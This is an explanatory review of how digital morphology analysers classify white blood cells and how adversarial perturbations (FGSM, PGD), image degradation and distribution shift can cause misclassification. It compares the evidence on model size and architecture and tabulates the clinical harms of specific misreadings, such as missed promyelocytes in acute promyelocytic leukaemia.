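# Adversarial robustness of medical image classifiers and the risks of misclassifying white blood cells

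## White blood cells, the differential count and image classifiers

White blood cells, or leucocytes, defend the body against infection. Their numbers and appearance change in infections, allergies, leukaemias and many other diseases. Laboratories track these changes with the differential count, a test that gives the share of each white cell type among the cells classified on a blood smear, usually 100 or 200 of them. For most of the test's history, a person classified the cells at a microscope. Many laboratories now also use a digital morphology analyser, which photographs the cells on the smear and proposes a class for each. It does this with an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one class on a fixed list.

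An image change too faint for a person to notice can alter a classifier's answer. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier stays accurate when someone has deliberately computed such a change. White-cell classifiers also fail without an attacker, for example when a photograph is blurred or a stain is unfamiliar. How much harm a failure can do depends partly on the laboratory's workflow, because a person normally checks the classifier's proposals before the result is reported.

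### From tube to report

A blood sample goes into a tube with an anticoagulant and then, in most hospitals, through an automated haematology analyser. The analyser counts thousands of cells by measuring how they disturb an electric current or scatter light, and sorts them into the five normal types, generally without photographing them. Often nobody makes a smear. The International Council for Standardization in Haematology (ICSH) recommends reporting the analyser's differential when the cells are normal and the analyser has raised no warning flag (Palmer, Briggs and colleagues, 2015, *ICSH recommendations for the standardization of nomenclature and grading of peripheral blood*). These analysers cannot classify abnormal white cells, so a flag or an odd result can send the sample on for a smear. An image classifier therefore tends to receive a more difficult mix of samples than the hospital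 handles overall.

A technician or a slide-making machine spreads a drop of blood into a thin film on glass and stains it, usually with a Romanowsky stain. These stains, which include Giemsa and Wright–Giemsa, are dye mixtures that colour nuclei purple and bring out the granules in the cell body. The slide then goes into the digital morphology analyser. *Artificial intelligence-assisted early screening of acute promyelocytic leukaemia in blood smears* describes how one such instrument, Mindray's MC-100i, photographs the cells. Using a low-power lens, it finds the region where the cells lie in a single even layer, away from edges and clumps, and locates the white cells there. It then photographs 200 of them through a high-power lens, and the software cuts out a separate picture of each.

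The classifier assigns each picture to a class, and the classes vary by instrument. The DC-1 has 12 classes of white cell, five for things that are not white cells (such as smudges and clumped platelets) and one called "other", according to *The Diagnostic Performance of the Cellavision DC-1 Digital Morphology Analyser*. A member of the laboratory staff then looks through the pictures grouped by proposed class, moves any that are in the wrong group, and releases the result, from which the software calculates the percentages (Pozdnyakova, 2025, *Hematopathology Practice in the Digital Era*). In the United States, the regulator has cleared these instruments only as a "pre-classifier", with a skilled operator making the final classification of every cell (Kim, Hur and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Application of Digital Morphology Analyzers*). With this review, a wrong proposal gets into the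 report only if the operator does not correct it.

However, the operator can correct only the cells in the gallery. Kim and colleagues note that analysers may miss abnormal cells at the edges or the thin end of the film, where an experienced technologist would look. They also cite a comparison on samples with very few white cells, in which the Sysmex DI-60 counted 8 cells per slide and people at the microscope counted 16.

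Chance also affects the result when so few cells are counted. Suppose 2% of a patient's white cells are blasts, very immature cells whose presence in the blood can signal acute leukaemia. Even if every cell is identified correctly, a 100-cell count will contain no blasts about 13% of the time, and a 200-cell count a little under 2% of the time. Palmer and colleagues note that the World Health Organization's 2008 classification recommends counting 200 cells in the work-up of acute myeloid leukaemia, while 100 is more usual in routine work.

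### What the eye uses to tell the cells apart

Five types make up nearly all the white cells in healthy blood. Their usual shares are about 60% neutrophils, 30% lymphocytes, 6% monocytes, 3% eosinophils and 1% basophils (Mousavi Kouzehkanan, Saghari and colleagues, 2022, *A large dataset of white blood cells containing cell locations and types*). The descriptions below follow Palmer and colleagues. Chromatin is the stained material of the nucleus, and a nucleolus is a distinct spot within the nucleus.

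| Cell | Diameter (µm) | Nucleus | Cytoplasm and granules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented neutrophil | 10–14 | Usually 3–4 lobes joined by thin threads | Pink, many small granules |
| Eosinophil | 12–17 | Usually 2 lobes | Full of large, even, orange granules |
| Basophil | 10–16 | Segmented, often hidden by granules | Pale blue, purple-black granules |
| Monocyte | 15–22 | Irregular, often kidney-shaped | Blue-grey, dust-like granules, sometimes small holes (vacuoles) |
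| Lymphocyte | 10–16 | Round and dense in small cells, looser in large ones | A thin rim in small cells, ample sky blue in large ones |
| Band neutrophil | 10–14 | Unsegmented, or lobes joined by a thick band | As in the segmented neutrophil |
| Metamyelocyte | Smaller than a myelocyte | Indented or kidney-shaped | Usually clear pink, with granules |
| Myelocyte | 10–18 | Round or oval, no nucleolus | Blue-pink, many red-violet granules |
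| Promyelocyte | 15–25 | Round or oval, nucleolus usually visible | Blue, with blue-violet and red granules |
| Blast (myeloblast) | 12–20 | Large, fine chromatin, one or more nucleoli | Blue, with or without granules |
| Variant lymphocyte | Larger than a normal lymphocyte | Often irregular, sometimes with a nucleolus | Often ample, pale to deep blue |
| Plasma cell | Larger than a small lymphocyte | Off-centre, coarsely clumped chromatin | Deep blue, with a pale zone beside the nucleus |

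Variant lymphocytes are lymphocytes whose appearance has changed, often in response to a virus. Palmer and colleagues prefer the term "reactive lymphocyte" when the cause is benign. Plasma cells develop from lymphocytes and produce antibodies. The rows from myeloblast up to band neutrophil are successive stages in the development of the segmented neutrophil, which normally takes place in the bone marrow. As the cell matures, its nucleus condenses, indents and then divides into lobes, while its cytoplasm turns from blue to pink. Promyelocytes, myelocytes and metamyelocytes are not usually present in normal blood.

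Acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL) is a form of acute leukaemia with a high early risk of fatal bleeding. The blood may contain abnormal promyelocytes, often with a kidney-shaped or two-lobed nucleus and a cytoplasm packed with granules. In a variant of the disease, the cells have few or no granules, so the most obvious cue is missing. Palmer and colleagues recommend counting abnormal promyelocytes as equivalent to blasts and telling the clinician directly that APL is likely.

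### Where experts disagree

The names in the table divide a continuous process into stages, and a cell between two stages does not clearly belong to either. Band neutrophils are the best-known example. *The band count imprecision* (Radišić Biljak, Jureša and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which all the relevant staff in seven Croatian hospital laboratories counted 100 cells on one smear per laboratory. In the laboratory with the widest spread, counts from the same slide ranged from 12 to 59 bands. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for bands ranged from 15.4% to 62.4% across the laboratories, but fell to between 3.0% and 7.7% when the researchers added bands and segmented neutrophils together. The staff could recognise neutrophils but disagreed on how thick the bridge between two lobes has to be for a cell to count as a band. The ICSH guideline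 therefore recommends counting bands as segmented neutrophils, although many laboratories and most image sets keep them separate.

Rarer and more serious cells are also hard to classify. *Evaluating AI in leukocyte classification* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the MC-100i with 15 morphologists on 19,174 cells from 104 patients. The instrument agreed with the reference labels on 95.97% of cells, ranking second among the 16. But the morphologists and the instrument gave none of the 75 promyelocytes a unanimous label. When a cell was between two stages of development, the morphologists tended to choose the later stage and the instrument the earlier one. Human readers also disagree about blasts. *WHO/ICC Classification for Myelodysplastic Neoplasms/Syndromes Performs Better for Subtype Cytomorphological Diagnosis?* found only fair agreement on the percentage of blasts in the blood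 (0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and agreement was worst where blasts made up 2–4% of cells.

This makes it harder to say what counts as a classifier's error. The reference labels in Xu and colleagues were the majority vote of three senior experts, and the team excluded cases where all three disagreed. (Some of the team work for Mindray, which makes the instrument.) Labelling a segmented neutrophil as a blast is clearly a mistake, but labelling a late promyelocyte as an early myelocyte may only differ from the experts' judgement of a borderline cell.

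### From pixels to a probability

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, with three per pixel for red, green and blue, each commonly running from 0 to 255. The cell pictures in the public competition *WBCBench 2026* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measure 368 by 368 pixels, so each one consists of 406,272 numbers. A convolutional neural network, the most common kind of image classifier in this field, slides small grids of weights across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The results form new grids, which the next layer processes in the same way. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger arrangements such as a lobed outline. The last layer produces one raw score for each class.

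A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities. If z_k is the raw score for class k, then

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all classes on the list. The probabilities are positive and add up to 1, and the class with the highest becomes the answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights, often millions of them, in small steps that raise the probability of the correct label on the training pictures. Nobody tells the network what a nucleus is. It may settle on the features a haematologist uses or on others that happen to go with the label.

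Some features are much easier for a network to recognise than others. Tsutsui, Pang and Wen (2023), in *WBCAtt*, trained a standard network to name 11 visible attributes of normal white cells. It scored about 99% on granule colour and 76% on nucleus shape. The higher score on colour is somewhat worrying, because a change of stain or lighting alters colour first.

The instrument gave one borderline cell from Xu and colleagues a probability of 0.62 for promyelocyte and 0.37 for myelocyte. The reference label was myelocyte, and nine of the 15 morphologists chose it too. Under softmax, those probabilities mean that the two raw scores differed by only about 0.5. A change to the image that raised the myelocyte score by slightly more than that relative to the promyelocyte score would have reversed the answer.

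A probability of 0.99 does not guarantee that a label is correct. Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among only the classes on the classifier's list, so a classifier trained only on the five normal types must assign a blast to one of them. If the raw score for lymphocyte is six points above each of the others, the output will be "lymphocyte, 0.99". Training also pushes probabilities towards 1 on the training images, which is little evidence of how the classifier will perform on other kinds of image. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of the labels to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct. A laboratory has to check calibration on its own images, and even good calibration describes an average over many cells and cannot show whether a particular cell is labelled correctly.

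### Ways a picture can mislead a classifier

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier misclassify it. For example, adding a faint speckle, calculated from the classifier's outputs, to a correctly classified photograph of a blast may change the label to "lymphocyte", even though the photograph looks the same to a haematologist. The altered image is x + δ, where x is the list of original pixel values and δ is the list of changes.

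The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any single value in that list, so |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of the full range. With a budget of 4/255, a pixel in the blast's cytoplasm with a blue value of 180 can change to anything from 176 to 184.

Ordinary degradation means blur, noise and changes in colour or lighting that arise without an attacker. For example, a monocyte's dust-like granules vanish when it is photographed slightly out of focus. Tian and colleagues simulated such faults. Their "mild" setting shifts brightness by up to 10 levels out of 255 and their "extreme" setting by up to 25, so even a mild fault can change individual pixels by more than an adversarial budget of 4/255 permits. An adversarial change does damage because, unlike a lighting fault, it moves every pixel in the direction that hurts the classifier most.

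Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images used to train a network and those it classifies in use. For example, a network trained on eosinophils from one hospital may be used at another where a different stain makes the granules look paler and browner. When Tsutsui and colleagues tried their network on a few pictures from outside sources, it sometimes got the colour of the cytoplasm wrong, though for most cells it still detected vacuoles, which depend less on colour. This kind of shift affects every slide from the new laboratory, including those of excellent technical quality. The WBCBench images cannot be used to test for it directly, because all 55,012 come from one institution with one staining method.

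### Counting the mistakes

Overall accuracy, the share of all cells classified correctly, hides failures on rare types. The invented counts below, for 1,000 cells, show how.

| True type | Called neutrophil | Called lymphocyte | Called blast | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophil (700) | 695 | 5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Lymphocyte (280) | 4 | 272 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
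| Blast (20) | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of true members of a class that the classifier finds. It found 8 of the 20 blasts, so its recall for blasts is 0.40. Precision is the share of cells given a label that belong to that class. Of the 12 cells the classifier labelled as blasts, 8 were blasts, so its precision is 0.67. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so the 20 blasts count as much as the 700 neutrophils. Here accuracy is 97.5% and macro-F1 is 0.82, even though the classifier missed 12 of the 20 blasts.

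Real results show the same gap. Across the ten best entries to WBCBench, average F1 was 0.98 for segmented neutrophils, 0.87 for blasts, 0.50 for promyelocytes and 0.42 for bands, and the winning entry reached a macro-F1 of 0.777 over 13 classes. Tian and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the rarity of some types and the resemblance between neighbouring ones, and less to the degraded images. Metric names can also mean different things in different papers. Xu and colleagues report an "accuracy" of 55.56% for variant lymphocytes, but their formula for single cell types calculates precision. There were 54 such cells and the sensitivity was 92.59%, so the instrument must have labelled 90 cells as variant lymphocytes, 50 of them correctly.

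### The public image sets

Most published experiments on white-cell classifiers use a handful of free image collections, four of which matter most for work on robustness. LISC is a small, old set of images of the normal cell types. *Classification of white blood cells (leucocytes) from blood smear imagery* (Asghar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) lists one study that used 257 of its images and another that used 400. Raabin-WBC, an Iranian set described by Mousavi Kouzehkanan and colleagues, has about 40,000 images of white cells and artefacts from 73 smears. The images were taken with two microscopes and two smartphone cameras, which makes the set useful for studying distribution shift. Its basophils come from a single patient with chronic myeloid leukaemia, so a network could in principle learn the tint of that slide instead of the appearance of a basophil.

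Acevedo, Merino and colleagues (2020) collected 17,092 images of normal blood cells in Barcelona and described them in *A dataset of microscopic peripheral blood cell images*. BloodMNIST is a reduced version of this dataset, first released at 28 by 28 pixels. Its eight classes group promyelocytes, myelocytes and metamyelocytes as "immature granulocytes" and include no blasts, so a robustness score on BloodMNIST does not show how a classifier would treat a leukaemic cell. C-NMC, from a 2019 competition, contains images of leukaemic lymphoblasts and normal immature lymphoid cells, and a classifier only has to distinguish between the two.

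## Why tiny image changes flip a medical classifier's answer

According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), researchers first reported in 2013 that a change too small to see could make a neural network misclassify an image. This seems odd, because a network that can classify thousands of different cells should also be able to classify one whose pixels have changed by a few levels of brightness. Much of the explanation is arithmetic, which is easiest to follow in a classifier far simpler than a neural network.

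### How small changes add up

Suppose a classifier chooses between "lymphocyte" and "blast" using a linear score. It multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

s = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n + b,

where the x_i are the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the w_i are the weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "lymphocyte" and a negative score means "blast". If each pixel value changes by δ_i, the score changes by the sum of all the products w_i·δ_i.

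A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, and an attacker who knows the weights can change each value by at most 1/255, which is one level of brightness. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change adds only about 0.00004 to the score, but together they add 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9.

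If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of the total then grows with the square root of the number of inputs and is √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015, which is nearly 400 times smaller. A person would see the same faint speckle in both altered pictures.

With two classes, a lead of 5.9 points corresponds to a softmax probability of about 0.997, so a shift of 5.9 from changing each value by one brightness level could reduce a near-certain blast classification to even odds. In this linear example, an attacker could erase a lead of 0.5, like that of the borderline cell from Xu and colleagues, by changing only one value in twelve by a single level.

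Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called it the generally accepted one. It depends on an assumption about the size of the weights. At 0.01 per weight, a WBCBench picture, which has 406,272 values, would allow a shift of about 16. But a classifier built for larger pictures might have smaller weights, and the shift would then grow more slowly or not at all. The arithmetic therefore shows that many small weights are enough to make a classifier fragile, but not that larger pictures are always easier to attack.

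The gap between 5.9 and 0.015 also means that a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail completely under attack. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) argues that the chance of failure under realistic changes matters more in practice than the worst case. However, realistic changes such as blur and poor lighting alter neighbouring pixels together, so their effects need not cancel, and they can move a score much further than independent noise does.

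### Computing the perturbation

To attack a neural network, an attacker uses the gradient of its error, because the network has no single list of weights whose signs could be read off. The gradient lists how quickly the error rises as each pixel value rises. The usual measure of error is the loss L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. The attack adjusts the picture to raise the same loss that training lowers by adjusting the weights.

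The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y)).

Here ∇_x L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. With a budget of 4/255, a blue value of 180 becomes 184 if raising it increases the loss, and 176 if lowering it does. For the linear classifier above, this formula gives exactly the perturbation that shifts the score most.

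Deep networks are linear only within separate regions of their input space. Most of their operations are multiplications and additions, but these are interleaved with simple switches that typically pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no switch flips, the network's raw scores are a linear function of the pixel values. When the pixel values change enough to flip a switch, the slope changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many of these linear regions. Lines in the FGSM direction tended to cross more of them than lines in random directions, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. The slope at the original image therefore only imperfectly predicts how the scores respond to the largest changes the budget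 allows.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by measuring the slope again after every small step:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)) ).

The attack runs as follows.

1. Add a random change within the budget to the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from its original. This is the projection Π.
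5. Return to step 2 and repeat for a fixed number of steps.

With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, the blue value of 180 might start at 182 and rise to 184. The next step would take it to 185, which exceeds the budget, so it is reset to 184. If the slope then changes sign, the value decreases. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "lymphocyte" for a blast, and instead steps in the direction that lowers the loss for "lymphocyte". Both methods are white-box attacks, which need the model's internal parameters, but an attacker without them can try a perturbation computed on a substitute model.

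The extra steps can make an attack much stronger. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked a network that separated malignant from benign skin lesions with 87.62% accuracy. At a budget of 1/255, accuracy fell to 29.98% under FGSM and to 0.43% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing only with FGSM would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

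### Patterns that predict the label and break easily

The arithmetic explains how an attacker can push a network across a decision boundary, but not why training produces a network that puts so much weight on faint patterns. One explanation is that these patterns help predict the correct label, and training that rewards only correct labels does not penalize their use.

In adversarial robustness research, a feature is any property of an image that is associated with a class. A robust feature still indicates the same class after a small adversarial perturbation, just as a face remains recognisable in a slightly distorted photograph. Such a perturbation can make a nonrobust feature indicate a different class. People generally can't recognise nonrobust features, which look like noise when isolated.

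Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested whether medical images contain nonrobust features that are useful for classification. Their five tasks came from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, and covered colon tissue (PathMNIST), chest X-rays, retinal scans (OctMNIST), abdominal CT and breast ultrasound. They did not test blood cells, although MedMNIST includes a blood cell dataset, BloodMNIST.

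The method comes from earlier work on everyday photographs. In an imaginary white-cell version, a researcher trains a network in the ordinary way and takes a picture of an eosinophil that it classifies correctly. She picks another class at random, say monocyte, uses PGD to perturb the picture until the network classifies it as a monocyte, and then labels it "monocyte". She does the same for every correctly classified training picture. To a haematologist, the resulting collection would look like ordinary cells with random labels, because only the patterns that PGD added are still related to the labels. The researcher then trains a new network from scratch on this collection and tests it on unaltered pictures with their true labels. If it does better than chance, it must have learned from the added patterns, and those patterns must also occur in real pictures of the class.

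Mouton and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 100 PGD steps. The new networks did well above chance on all five tasks. Balanced accuracy (the average of recall over the classes) was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. This is fairly direct evidence that the perturbations carry information about the classes, even though they look like noise.

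The team also trained networks to rely mainly on robust features. They used adversarial training, which perturbs the training pictures in ways that make the current model fail. They then compared these networks with ordinary ones on clean pictures, on pictures with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise, contrast changes and compression, and under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, with perturbations limited to 4/255.

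| Task and training | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Across the five tasks, giving up nonrobust features lowered scores on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. On corrupted images, the adversarially trained networks did better than the standard ones on every task except chest X-rays. So the patterns an attacker exploits seem to be partly the same ones that fail when an image is blurred or noisy. The overlap is far from complete. On PathMNIST, the adversarially trained network scored lower on corrupted images than under attack, which makes sense if the corruptions change pixels by more than 4/255.

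The team repeated part of the work at 8/255 and saw the same trends. However, they used only one convolutional design and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. They also acknowledge that training the ordinary networks on corrupted pictures, which they did not do, could narrow the gap. White blood cell classifiers seem likely to use nonrobust features too, since five very different kinds of medical image all contained them. But the size of the trade-off varied so much between tasks that nobody can predict it for a blood smear without measuring it.

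### Whether medical classifiers are unusually fragile

Ma and colleagues claimed in 2019 that medical classifiers are easier to attack than classifiers of everyday photographs. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin images. PGD with a budget of 1/255 cut accuracy from 91.03% to zero on the retinal photographs and from 93.99% to zero on the X-rays. They wrote that attacks on everyday photographs often need a budget of more than 8/255.

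Ma and colleagues offered two reasons why tiny changes can flip a medical classifier's answer. The first is that medical images can be full of biological texture. Maps of the gradient showed that the network was sensitive over large areas of the image, including areas with no bearing on the diagnosis. They called this only a partial explanation, because everyday photographs can also have complex textures. The second reason, which they considered more important, is that the network is too complex for the task. They argued that ResNet-50, which was designed to sort everyday photographs into a thousand classes, is more complex than a simple medical task requires. In their plots, the loss rose extremely steeply around medical images and stayed fairly flat around everyday ones. Where the loss is steep, a small change to the image can greatly increase the network's error.

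The collapse is not in doubt, but the comparison is weak. The 8/255 figure comes from another team's targeted attacks, which had to produce one particular wrong answer, often out of hundreds. Ma and colleagues accepted any wrong answer, and with two classes there is only one. Their chest X-ray network was also poor before the attack, with an AUROC of 0.61. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance.) Together with its accuracy of 94%, this suggests that most of the images belonged to one class and that the network had learned little more than to predict that class.

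General image classifiers also fail under attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested them with AutoAttack and found that nearly all of those without special defences fell below 10% accuracy. If medical classifiers differ, it must be in how small a change is enough to flip their answers.

Konz and Mazurowski (2024) made a fairer comparison in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*. They used seven radiology datasets and four datasets of everyday images or digits, all with two classes, the same image size and the same training set sizes. They attacked six convolutional networks with FGSM at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The loss typically rose more on the medical images, which supports Ma and colleagues' claim for radiology.

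Konz and Mazurowski link the difference to what they call label sharpness, a measure of how alike two images can be while having different labels:

K = max |y_j − y_k| / ‖x_j − x_k‖,

where the y are labels of 0 or 1, the double bars denote the distance between two images, and the maximum runs over all pairs in a sample of 1,000. K is large when two nearly identical images have different labels. It was about 0.00025 for the medical sets and 0.0001 for the others. This makes intuitive sense, because a small tumour changes the label of a scan while leaving most of the picture as it was, whereas a cat and a lorry differ almost everywhere. If a network has to change its answer over a short distance, an attacker has less far to go.

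The correlation between K and the damage done by FGSM ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 across the six networks at 1/255, and from 0.18 to 0.58 at 8/255. This is moderate at best, and a correlation across 11 datasets can't establish the cause. K also depends on the single closest pair of images with different labels, so one mislabelled image could determine it. That would be a real problem for white cells, because experts often disagree about neighbouring stages. The study included no microscopy, though K might be high for a task such as separating band from segmented neutrophils. Konz and Mazurowski examined skin images separately, and the results often fell between those for radiology and those for everyday photographs.

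*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a 2026 study of malaria microscopy, repeats the claim from earlier reviews that medical image classifiers are more fragile than classifiers of everyday images. For stained blood cells, this remains a reasonable guess based on other kinds of image. There is less evidence for the explanation based on steep loss. *SORA* (2026) plotted the loss around everyday photographs, colon tissue and kidney cells after ordinary training and found no consistent pattern, but it was designed to study a failure of adversarial training, not to compare medical with everyday images.

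Ma and colleagues also trained networks on chest X-rays with three and four classes. An FGSM attack at 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 16.26% with two classes, 10.07% with three and 3.01% with four. The networks with more classes were already less accurate before the attack, but the trend is a concern for white-cell classifiers, which often have a dozen classes or more.

Ma and colleagues also found that the attacks were easy to detect. They trained simple detectors on the numbers that the network computes just before its final answer. One type of detector had an AUROC above 0.98 in every test, and detectors trained on one attack also detected the others. Detection was easy on medical images because the perturbations shifted the network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant areas. But these attacks were not designed to evade detection. *Medical Aegis* (2021) describes an attack that makes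 the network's internal numbers resemble those of a clean image, and it completely bypassed the leading detectors of the time.

### Whether a smaller network is safer

Ma and colleagues blamed oversized networks but did not compare networks of different sizes. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. They trained five convolutional networks from scratch, a plain five-layer network called CBR-LargeT and four ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers. All five were between 95% and 97.5% accurate on clean images. The team then used targeted attacks to push each network towards the class it had scored as least likely. Accuracy under PGD was as follows:

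| Images | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Skin | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| Retinal scan | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |

Rodriguez and colleagues advise anyone without the resources for a proper defence to choose the smallest network that performs adequately. The results support this less well than they first appear to. The team chose the budget for each row to show the widest gap between the best and worst networks. Although the 8-layer ResNet did best of the ResNets, performance did not decline steadily beyond 20 layers. The big gap is between CBR-LargeT and all the ResNets, but CBR-LargeT differs from them in design as well as depth. Its five layers have large filters and contain about 8.5 million weights, going by the dimensions in the paper, so it is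 not a tiny network.

After adversarial training, the models' robustness ranking depended on the type of image. ResNet-8 was the most robust on chest X-rays and skin images, but on retinal scans its accuracy under attack was only 47.28%, compared with 67.95% for ResNet-50.

Recent work gives little reason to think that small networks are safer from attack. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tested compact networks trained from scratch on seven MedMNIST sets, and on BloodMNIST their average scores under attack were only about 0.10 to 0.17. For ordinary image degradation, the evidence favours larger networks. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared ResNets with twelve pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge numbers of tissue images. The foundation models were consistently more robust than the ResNets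 under eleven realistic image changes, although the mid-sized ones did as well as the largest or better. A laboratory that chose a small network to guard against attackers might therefore get one that copes worse with blur and changes in staining, which are much more likely to occur.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Researchers have given similar advice about the choice of architecture. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns how each patch relates to all the others, whereas a convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, using stained slides of tumour tissue, which are closer to blood smears than X-rays are. The networks had to separate three subtypes of kidney cancer in one task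 and two subtypes of stomach cancer in the other. The team trained each network on patients from one source and tested it on 249 patients from another. PGD changed the AUROC as follows.

| Attack strength (ε) | ResNet, kidney | Vision transformer, kidney | ResNet, stomach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
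| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

An AUROC of zero is far worse than guessing. The attack completely reversed the ranking, so every case of one subtype scored as more typical of the other. The vision transformer held up much better than the ResNet, including on the stomach slides. Its gradients were smaller, which fits the linear argument, because the same change in the pixels moves the score less when the slope is smaller.

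Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that pathology should move to vision transformers because they are inherently protected against attacks. But the attack strengths in the table are extremely low. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the strongest is about 0.4 of one brightness level, roughly a tenth of the common limit of 4/255. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the attacked image as one would round the perturbation away. An attacker would have to add the perturbation after the software opened the file.

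When the team raised the strength to 0.1, the transformer's advantage almost disappeared. PGD succeeded on 64.00% of image tiles with the ResNet and 60.89% with the transformer, and under AutoAttack the transformer did slightly worse than the ResNet. The team played down this result because they considered 0.1 to be at the threshold of what a person can see. To find that threshold, they had shown a doctor three tiles, each attacked at 50 different strengths, without revealing the strengths. The doctor began to notice the noise at about 0.19 for attacks on the ResNet and 0.13 for attacks on the transformer, so by that measure an attack at 0.1 would still be invisible. One observer and three tiles are also too few to set a limit for pathologists in general, let alone for people reading blood smears. The team reported no results between 0.0015 and 0.1, the range most other studies use.

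Later comparisons don't support a general rule. *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) found the opposite ranking on skin images. The vision transformer was the most accurate model on clean images, but its accuracy fell to 27.6% under attack, below two convolutional networks, and only adversarial training brought it back up to 90.0%. Training methods may explain part of the disagreement. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises a 2021 experiment on everyday photographs in which Bai and colleagues compared transformers and convolutional networks of similar size, trained the same way. The two were equally robust under PGD and AutoAttack, although the transformer still coped better with unfamiliar kinds of image. The type of attack also matters. *AMGAA*, a 2026 paper on attacking vision transformers, calls their supposed advantage controversial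 and notes that they may be more vulnerable than convolutional networks to attacks on selected patches.

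## Working out what a misread white cell does to a patient

Most robustness studies count every wrong label equally, but some errors harm patients far more than others. If a classifier calls a segmented neutrophil a band, the doctor will usually do nothing differently. If it mistakes the abnormal promyelocytes of APL for monocytes, the patient may bleed to death within days. The table below lists the main errors by what a clinician would probably do next, assuming that the operator has not corrected the labels and that enough cells are mislabeled to change the report.

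| True class | Read as | What the clinician does or omits | How soon harm can follow | What else may reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal promyelocyte (APL) | Monocyte or another normal cell | Does not start emergency treatment | Hours to days | Bleeding, low platelets, abnormal clotting tests |
| Abnormal promyelocyte (APL) | Blast or ordinary promyelocyte | Suspects leukaemia, but may not start the APL drug at once | Hours to days | Clotting tests, an expert's look at the smear, genetic tests |
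| Blast | Lymphocyte or monocyte | Does not refer the patient or order leukaemia tests | Usually days to weeks | Analyser flag, anaemia, low platelets, symptoms that persist |
| Normal or reactive cell | Blast | Orders more tests, possibly a bone marrow sample | Days, mainly worry and an unneeded procedure | Expert review, flow cytometry |
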